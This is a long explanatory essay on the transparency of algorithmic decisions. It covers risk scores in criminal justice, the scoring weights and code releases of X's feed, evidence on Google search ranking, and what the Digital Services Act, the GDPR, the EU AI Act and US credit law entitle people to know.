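Four days after the suspension, the service changed *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry lists the risk categories, links to the validation study and gives the tool's status as "In development". It also states that the choice of weights is scientifically based and that meaningful human intervention always takes place. A defendant who relied on the entry would not learn that the software had used a wrong weight, or that the Inspectorate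 doubted whether the human intervention was meaningful.

### Scores that decide by themselves

Officials in Wisconsin and the Netherlands could overrule the score, but under a Louisiana law that took effect in August 2024, prisoners are eligible for parole only if a state tool called TIGER rates them as low risk. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that TIGER uses facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and work history, and does not account for what prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves. They described Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who could no longer go before the parole board because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

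Knowing the formula would help a prisoner whose record contains a mistake, though it would do little for Alexander, who can't change his age at first arrest. Under a fixed cut-off, someone can lose a hearing because of one wrong entry that he might have pointed out there. A state that uses such a cut-off therefore has a stronger duty to check each score than a court that treats the score as one piece of advice.

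Michigan plans to pilot a prison classification system in December 2026. Prisons use classification to decide matters such as how closely to guard someone. Before the pilot starts, officials could calculate the results for a few dozen invented cases by hand and compare them with the software's. If they also gave each prisoner the weights and his own answers, he could repeat the calculation himself.

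## What disclosure reveals about search ranking and social media feeds

A risk score like OxRec rates one person with a formula that fits on a page. A search engine or social media feed chooses among thousands of items for each user, and the company can change the selection method from week to week. Outsiders still know a good deal about two of these systems. Court evidence and a leak have exposed parts of Google's search ranking, and X (formerly Twitter) has published several versions of the code for its main feed.

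### From candidates to a score

Scoring every post on X for every user would take too long, so the program first gathers a few thousand candidates. X describes two sources of candidates in the notes to the code it released in January 2026. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches for promising posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For that search, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and a second does the same for each post. The program then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. If the user's list is (2, −1), a post with the list (3, 1) gets 6 − 1 = 5 and a post with (1, 3) gets 2 − 3 = −1, so the first is the better candidate.

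A transformer then predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. A formula combines the predictions:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the action

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but X's staff choose the weights, which the company published in August 2026. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, lists the weights, and another walk-through of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the same main values. The table applies three of the weights to two posts that one user might see, using invented probabilities.

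| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Score | | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0.025 + 0.200 − 0.117 = 0.108 |

The photo comes first. With the weight of 13.5 that Twitter gave replies in 2023, and the other weights unchanged, the photo would score 0.235 and the insult 0.448, so the insult would come first. Any reply weight above 6.4 reverses the order, even though the posts, the user and the model's predictions stay the same.

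### Google's hand-built signals

Google describes its search ranking in general terms and keeps the details secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice brought in 2020. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president who worked on search, testified at the trial in 2023 that Google's older methods first reduce the matching pages to a few hundred. Learned models then adjust the scores. One of them, RankBrain, dates from 2015 and looks at only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it takes a lot of computing power. DeepRank, which uses a language model, followed in 2019.

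In February 2025 the department's lawyers interviewed another Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, and their notes became an exhibit. According to the notes, Kim said Google builds the vast majority of its signals by hand so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. A signal is a measurement that affects a page's position, such as how well its text matches the query. He named RankBrain and DeepRank as exceptions. He thought Microsoft had made its search engine harder to repair by relying on complicated learned functions.

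Engineers who build ranking signals by hand still use data. An engineer may fit a curve to human judges' ratings of pages, then choose thresholds for it. But each signal has a meaning, and an engineer can adjust it separately.

The notes are a lawyer's summary of a call, and a Google engineer might be expected to praise Google's methods over a rival's. But Nayak made a similar point under oath, saying that handing the whole ranking over to deep learning would be risky because the result would be hard to control. This is good evidence for Rudin's claim that people maintain a model better when they can follow it, since Google could afford any model it liked. It doesn't show that readable signals were enough on their own, because Google added learned models at the top of the results, where users look most. The readability benefited Google's engineers but nobody outside the company.

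In May 2024 two search marketing specialists, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published analyses of internal Google documentation that had leaked online. The documentation listed about 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store about pages, links and users' behaviour. Some recorded "good" and "bad" clicks, and one was called "siteAuthority". Google's representatives had previously played down the role of clicks and denied using a general score for a website's authority. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

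The warning was self-serving but fair. The COMPAS documentation at least gave the form of the sum, while the leak gave only the names of possible inputs. A listed attribute might have a large effect on ranking, or Google might have stopped using it years ago. The trial evidence settles the matter for clicks, because Nayak testified that a system called Navboost uses 13 months of records of what people clicked. There is no such testimony about "siteAuthority", so its role remains uncertain.

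Neither the exhibits nor the leak shows whether Google favours its own services, as Pasquale asked. In 2017 the European Commission found that it did so for shopping comparison, after examining internal documents and the results of about 1.7 billion real searches. The Commission found that Google placed its own service at or near the top, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. Investigators with legal powers could establish this without the public seeing the formula.

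### X's code from 2023 to 2026

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that key parameters, lists of inputs and the models' weights were missing or described only in outline. The numbers in the scoring formula were in a separate documentation file. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 13.5 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much.

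Other readers of the code found a different list, which Social Media Today reproduced. It gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, so a like was worth 30 replies, whereas in the first list a reply was worth 54 likes. The second list probably came from an earlier ranking stage that used less computation to narrow down the candidates before the main model scored them. Someone who had the code but didn't know which stage mattered more could have drawn the opposite conclusion about what Twitter rewarded.

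Readers embarrassed Twitter by finding a label in the code for posts by Musk, alongside others for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. The newsletter Platformer had reported a month earlier that engineers were multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The published code contained no such multiplier, but Twitter could have removed it, left it out of the release, or never used it.

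Musk promised in January 2026 to release the code for a new version of the feed within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land. X published the code on 20 January, and larger updates followed in May and August.

| Release | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for most of the feed, and the scoring weights in a separate file | Trained models and training data |
| January 2026 | Code for the new feed, its filters and a list of 15 predicted actions | Scoring weights, trained model and training data |
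| May 2026 | A small trained model, and code for placing ads and classifying posts | Scoring weights, live model and training data |
| August 2026 | Scoring weights, model settings and adjustments to the scores | Live model, training data and some systems for detecting rule-breaking |

The January release therefore contained less about the weights than the 2023 release. X said it had left them out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. The May release includes a small model, which X (2026) describes as having two layers, that lets outsiders run the whole process, though its predictions may differ from those of the live model.

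X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". According to the newsletter helloai, engineers had designed hundreds of inputs for the models in the 2023 system. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the new transformer instead receives a record of what the user recently liked, replied to and watched, covering the last 128 posts they engaged with. The published code supports X's claim as it applies to the predictions.

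It does not support Musk's broader description of the feed as "purely AI". People still set the weights and write filters that remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also found hand-set adjustments that follow the weighted sum. For example, a post by a stranger keeps 75% of its score, as does a reply or repost by someone the user follows. One post by a little-known author may move up to around the fifteenth place. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the program multiplies their scores by

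0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. If the holiday photo were its author's second post, its score would fall from 0.150 to 0.094, and the insult would overtake it.

X still uses hand-written rules for policies such as variety, but it no longer uses hand-built inputs to predict behaviour. Google's engineers kept hand-built inputs for most of their system so that they could trace faults. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X's change hides decisions even from the company's own engineers.

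### What the code leaves out

The August release reveals a lot about X's priorities. Copying a link to a post has 40 times the weight of a like, and visiting the author's profile carries no weight. The weight for a reply rises from 5 to 20 when the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow also go through 26 checks that posts from followed accounts skip, so a spam filter can hide a post from non-followers while the author's followers still see it.

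The releases also reveal changes of policy. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the fact that the formula apparently did not predict how long a user would pause on a post, because rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second the user is predicted to spend on it, so anyone who shares the institute's concern can now object to a specific number.

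Even a published formula is easy to misread. This one uses predictions about the person who may see the post, not counts of what other people have done. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight of 234 is 468 times the like weight of 0.5. The insult in the example lost 0.117 points because the model estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance that this user would report it. For a user who enjoys such insults, it might lose almost nothing. The report weight has to be large partly because reports are so rare that their probability would otherwise have no noticeable effect.

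Specialists can make the same mistake. Lazzaroni told Engadget that the 2023 version had used actual numbers of likes and shares, but according to the documentation that NYU's center quotes, that version, too, used predicted probabilities.

The largest gap in the disclosure is the model's predictions. The code does not show why the model gives the insult a 4% chance of a reply, whether it gives similar insults from the left and the right the same chance, or what it has learned about a user's temper. Within days of the January release, posts on X were advising people to publish videos or stick to one subject. Thickstun said the people posting this advice could not possibly have learned it from the code. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would most like to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the rules around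 it.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the live feed runs the published code. In July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the live system matches it, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports. The August release did not include all the code, though X had let outside specialists review it before publication, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Reviewing code doesn't show what runs on the company's servers. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Kroll and colleagues propose for courts could in principle show that the reviewed code is what runs, but they would take a lot of computation for a large neural network that scores thousands of posts per request.

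X is also testing a page where users can see labels that limit the reach of their account or posts. The page is open to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. For someone who suspects that X is hiding her posts, a list of the labels on her account is more useful than the source code, though she still has to rely on X to report every label.

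### Tests on real feeds

Researchers have to study real users to find out what a feed does to them. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter's first code release, and published their audit in 2025. They compared the ranking algorithm's top ten or so posts for each user with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the user about all of them.

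| | Chosen by the algorithm | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts that expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political posts hostile to the other side | 46% | 38% |

The algorithm's political posts made users feel worse about their opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Nothing in the published formula refers to anger. The effect probably arises because the weights reward replies and people reply to posts that annoy them, but nobody could establish that from the weights alone. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced the anger and hostility, though seemingly in part by removing posts from users' political opponents.

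The audit measured what the algorithm selected but not whether those selections changed anyone's views. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's cooperation. They asked 1,256 volunteers to install a browser extension that used a language model to detect posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The effect on each person was small, but it appeared within days, and a platform could produce it in millions of people by changing how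 it ranks posts.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole algorithm in 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise subjects that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. The switch did not significantly change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

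Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. This would have been hard to predict from the code, because it depends on what users do over several weeks.

Random assignment makes this evidence persuasive. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic had instead compared Musk's posts before and after mid-July 2024 and found that views rose by 138% and reposts by 238%. They suspected a change to the algorithm, but Musk had endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, less than an hour after a gunman shot at Trump, and this would have drawn attention to Musk's posts under any algorithm.

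The audit and Gauthier's experiment also tested a system that X has since replaced. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a newer Stanford-led study reached a similar conclusion, that X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest. Companies can change a feed faster than academics can publish, so researchers need to repeat such studies regularly.

### Spam as a reason for secrecy

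Platforms say they need secrecy because spammers would exploit anything they published. X withheld the scoring weights on security grounds in January 2026 but published them that August, which suggests that security requires less secrecy than the company first claimed. In August it withheld only some parts on these grounds, including systems that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

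It is sensible to withhold a working copy of a spam filter, because spammers could use it to test messages privately. Suppose each reworded version of a spam message has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter (an invented figure). A spammer who tries 60 versions on a private copy has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one that works. Without a copy, he has to test them on the live site, where he may lose an account each time one fails.

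The weights are harder to exploit this way because they multiply the model's predictions, so a hundred fake accounts copying the link to a post don't add a hundred times 20 points to its score. The fake activity might still influence the model when X next trains it. Fixed thresholds are easier to game. For example, a video has to last ten seconds to earn one of the bonuses, apparently to keep very short clips from getting inflated scores. Anyone who reads the rule can post an eleven-second clip, but this does little damage.

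A more serious problem is that people can game the formula without faking engagement. Rudin's answer to the gaming objection is weaker here than in criminal justice, because someone who learns that replies count ten times as much as likes can attract them by writing something more interesting or by insulting somebody. If insults are easier to write, publishing the weight encourages them. Keeping it secret would not help much, because users can see which posts spread. A lower reply weight would reduce the incentive, and critics can more easily demand one when they know the current figure.

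Google has a stronger case for secrecy, since ranking slightly higher in search results can be worth a lot of money and many signals, such as links between websites, are easy to fake. The 2024 leak is a poor test of whether disclosure helps spammers, because it contained no weights and Google could change any signal that spammers began to exploit. Companies can also share information with selected parties without making it public. In September 2025, the judge in the antitrust case ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, under conditions that protect privacy and security.

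### The Digital Services Act

European law requires both public explanations and confidential access. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest services, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, explain why some matter more than others, and tell users how they can change them. A platform could meet much of this duty by saying that it shows users posts they are likely to reply to or share. X does this, but saying so would not have revealed the anger that Milli and colleagues measured.

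Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A feed that shows the newest posts first can satisfy this requirement. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom in its case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered such a feed but made it hard to find, and returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save each user's choice.

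The option of a chronological feed gives people control over what they see next. Gauthier's experiment suggests that switching to it may not undo the algorithm's earlier effects, because the chronological feed will keep showing accounts that the algorithm led them to follow.

Article 40 lets researchers request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Those who pass an official vetting process can also request internal data to study risks to society, under rules that took effect in October 2025. A platform may ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, so the law treats spam and manipulation as reasons for safeguards, not for refusing all access.

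In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations, its first fine under the act. One violation was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data automatically. The others concerned X's blue check marks and its advertising archive. X was preparing to publish its code a month after the Commission had found that it blocked the kind of data collection that outside tests depend on. The Commission had also preliminarily found in October that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

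None of these findings concerned the ranking. The Commission had asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system in January 2025, and a year later it extended its investigation to cover the switch to the Grok-based model. It can require X to disclose more than any code release has so far, including how X designed and tested the system. That could reveal whether X's engineers measured the effect of a lower reply weight and what they found.

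## What the law entitles people to know about a decision

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their ranking in general terms. A borrower whose bank has turned her down needs to know about that specific decision: whether the bank had the correct facts about her, which of them counted against her, and what would have changed the outcome. European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and American credit law each entitle her to some of this information.

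### The dispute over a right to explanation

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, deal with automated decisions. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If a program makes significant decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

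Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

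Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding on their own. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it required only a general description of how a system works, not reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is not "meaningful" unless it helps people use their other rights, such as contesting the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), later took a position close to Selbst and Powles's.

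### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 looked easy to avoid if one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The SCHUFA case (CJEU, 2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

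If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, the applicant could not have got the information from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed it to her and the lender generally would not have had it. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency that calculates such a score breaches it unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

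The ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that refused 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would clearly be drawing strongly on the score. If its loan officers approved 40 of every 100, the agency could argue that people were making the decisions. The CJEU did not say what refusal rate between these two would count as drawing strongly on the score.

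### What an explanation has to contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

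An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more. The court responsible for enforcing the ruling asked an expert what the company should disclose. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company's account was accurate.

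The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it reached. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that person can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

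The CJEU suggested that an explanation might be sufficient if it told her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The CJEU's objection to formulas is also narrow. A five-item scoring card is a formula, but a borrower can read it, so a lender that sent her the card with her points filled in would have a good case that it had complied.

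A company can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk. Under this procedure, a judge may examine a model's weights without the borrower seeing them, much as Pasquale wanted independent reviewers to examine secret systems in confidence.

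CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce the right. More than five years after the first court found in her favour, judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A bank's lending decision falls outside Article 22 if a loan officer really makes it, even with a score on the screen. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers this situation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

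The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Article 86 is likely to be used mainly for decisions in which a person took a real part. Even that use may shrink for consumer loans, because a 2023 directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. Member states are due to apply the directive from November 2026.

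Article 86 also covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, apart from those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes software that assesses creditworthiness or estimates whether someone will reoffend. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The wording that activeMind.legal reproduces requires deployers to tell people that they are using such a system on them. Banks that use one to check creditworthiness must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, as the German engineering association VDE explains.

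Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Those in the third annex, such as credit scoring and reoffending tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Those built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it depends on the rule that classes a system as high-risk, which the Omnibus did postpone. The most natural reading is that nobody can make much use of the right before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

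A private lender may be able to avoid it for much longer. The Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies of the same model, so a company that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling an unchanged version after the starting date. A bank that bought one would still owe its customers an explanation under the GDPR if the decision was automated. But older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that the Omnibus left unchanged.

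### Whether a fixed formula is an AI system

The AI Act's duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital adds that this inference must go beyond basic data processing, through learning, reasoning or modelling, and excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

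The Dutch Inspectorate concluded that OxRec qualifies as an AI system because a statistical procedure derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. It decided that the probation service's three tools for sex offenders do not qualify, because people devised their rules. OxRec qualifies even though its formula doesn't change while the service uses it, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

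Bijlsma and colleagues find the reasoning about OxRec plausible but not conclusive. In a regression like OxRec's, people decide which facts to include and how they combine, and the procedure sets only the weights. A neural network also finds combinations that nobody specified, such as young defendants with many convictions. One could reasonably argue that only the neural network infers anything. But a common method for filtering spam also only sets weights, and computer scientists call it machine learning. The European Commission favours a broad reading in its guidelines, but these do not bind the courts.

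Bijlsma and colleagues are less persuaded by the Inspectorate's separation of OxRec from the other three tools, because those tools also rest on statistical research. The exclusion for rules written by people seems to be meant for software that sorts or filters a database. They leave the question to the CJEU, but note that a broad definition would cover ordinary statistics in education, finance and medicine, while a narrow one would leave out tools that can affect whether someone goes to prison.

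Simple models could therefore fall outside the Act. A judge can fill in the five-item card for reoffending on paper, and a paper form is not "machine-based", even though a program chose the items and points. The defendant can read the card, so losing the right to an explanation would matter little. The duties on data and testing would be a greater loss, because a simple tool may never have been validated on the people it scores, as was the case with two of the Dutch tools for sex offenders.

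The GDPR avoids this problem because its rules on automated decisions do not mention AI. They cover both a two-input formula and a neural network, as long as a computer does the processing.

### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she did not reach its qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the credit score the lender used, the main factors that lowered that score, and a free copy of the report.

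The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons for a decision is unlikely to help her. The reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant would find it odd. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

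For a scoring system, the commentary accepts two ways of finding the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and a borrower scores 75 (all figures invented):

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
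|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 27 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 25 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 108 | 27 | 33 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name debts and credit history under the first method, and income and debts under the second. Both notices would be lawful and would accurately describe the same model.

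A complex model doesn't assign fixed points to each factor, so a lender needs another way to divide up the score. SHAP is an obvious candidate because it gives each input a share of the score, and the lender can turn the inputs that, by this measure, hurt the borrower's score most into standard phrases for the notice. If SHAP compares the borrower with all applicants, this approach resembles the commentary's second method.

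The weaknesses of SHAP then carry over into the notice. A version that allows for correlations can attribute part of a decision to an input the model never used, which would break the rule that reasons be factual. Even when SHAP shows that income counted against an applicant, a somewhat higher income might not have helped. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The agency can withdraw this guidance, but the regulation itself requires specific reasons.

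### One refusal under three laws

Suppose the same borrower has debts of €14,000, and would have scored just over 100 if they had been €4,000. These are the least detailed letters that would probably satisfy each law:

| Law | Situation | What the lender would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Any refusal | "We have refused your application. The principal reasons are existing debts and length of credit history." |
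| GDPR | A program decided | "A program refused your application using your income, debts, missed payments and length of credit history. Your debts counted most against you. With debts of €4,000 you would have passed. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give your view and contest it." |
| Article 86 | A loan officer decided with the help of a score | "A program scored your application below our usual pass mark. Our loan officer considered the score together with your temporary job contract, and refused the loan mainly because of your debts and the contract." |

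The American letter is the least informative, but the borrower doesn't have to know the law to find out that she can have reasons. The detailed European explanations are for people who request them. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. The letter in the last row may fall short of that. It names the main elements, as Article 86 requires, but the borrower can't tell from it whether paying off her debts would have been enough to change the decision.

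### The defendant's position

An American shop that refuses someone a store card must give more specific reasons than Eric Loomis could get for his COMPAS scores. Regulation B, which requires those reasons, applies only to credit, and no equivalent federal rule covers risk scores in court. A defendant has protections that a borrower lacks, including a lawyer, a hearing and a judge who must justify the sentence, but they are of limited use in challenging a score when its calculation is secret.

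European defendants are also entitled to know less than European borrowers. The GDPR does not cover data that criminal justice authorities process to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate directive does. It restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not include the "logic involved".

Article 86 covers reoffending tools, unless EU or national law makes an exception. But it applies to a decision "taken by the deployer", and with a tool like OxRec, the probation service uses the software while a judge passes sentence. The service could argue that it only gave advice. SCHUFA argued the same about its credit scores, and the CJEU rejected the argument. The court might do so again if judges nearly always followed the reoffending score, but the argument would be harder to reject if they weighed the score against other evidence.

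### Whether the explanation must be faithful

Under the GDPR, an explanation can leave out a great deal, but what it includes must be faithful. The words "actually applied" rule out an account like the one CK received, which pointed to the opposite result. Regulation B similarly requires the real principal reasons. Article 86 does not mention accuracy, but a false explanation could hardly count as meaningful.

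Enforcing this is harder. CK could see that something was wrong because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible list of reasons that its model had not used, she could not have known. The CJEU did not give her the comparison list the expert wanted, and left it to an authority or court to examine anything confidential. An authority with access to the model could check a counterfactual by running the model once with the lower debts. A ranking of reasons is harder to verify, because two accepted methods can produce different rankings.

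None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The CJEU ruled that complexity is no excuse, which implies that companies may use complex models if they can explain the results. The AI Act requires the people who supervise a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output. It mentions interpretation tools as one way to do so, and these could include post-hoc methods. None of the laws includes either of Rudin's proposed rules, so a lender may use a black box without checking whether a readable model would predict as well. The laws do give lenders a practical reason to prefer a readable model, since they could take the reasons for a refusal directly from its calculation.
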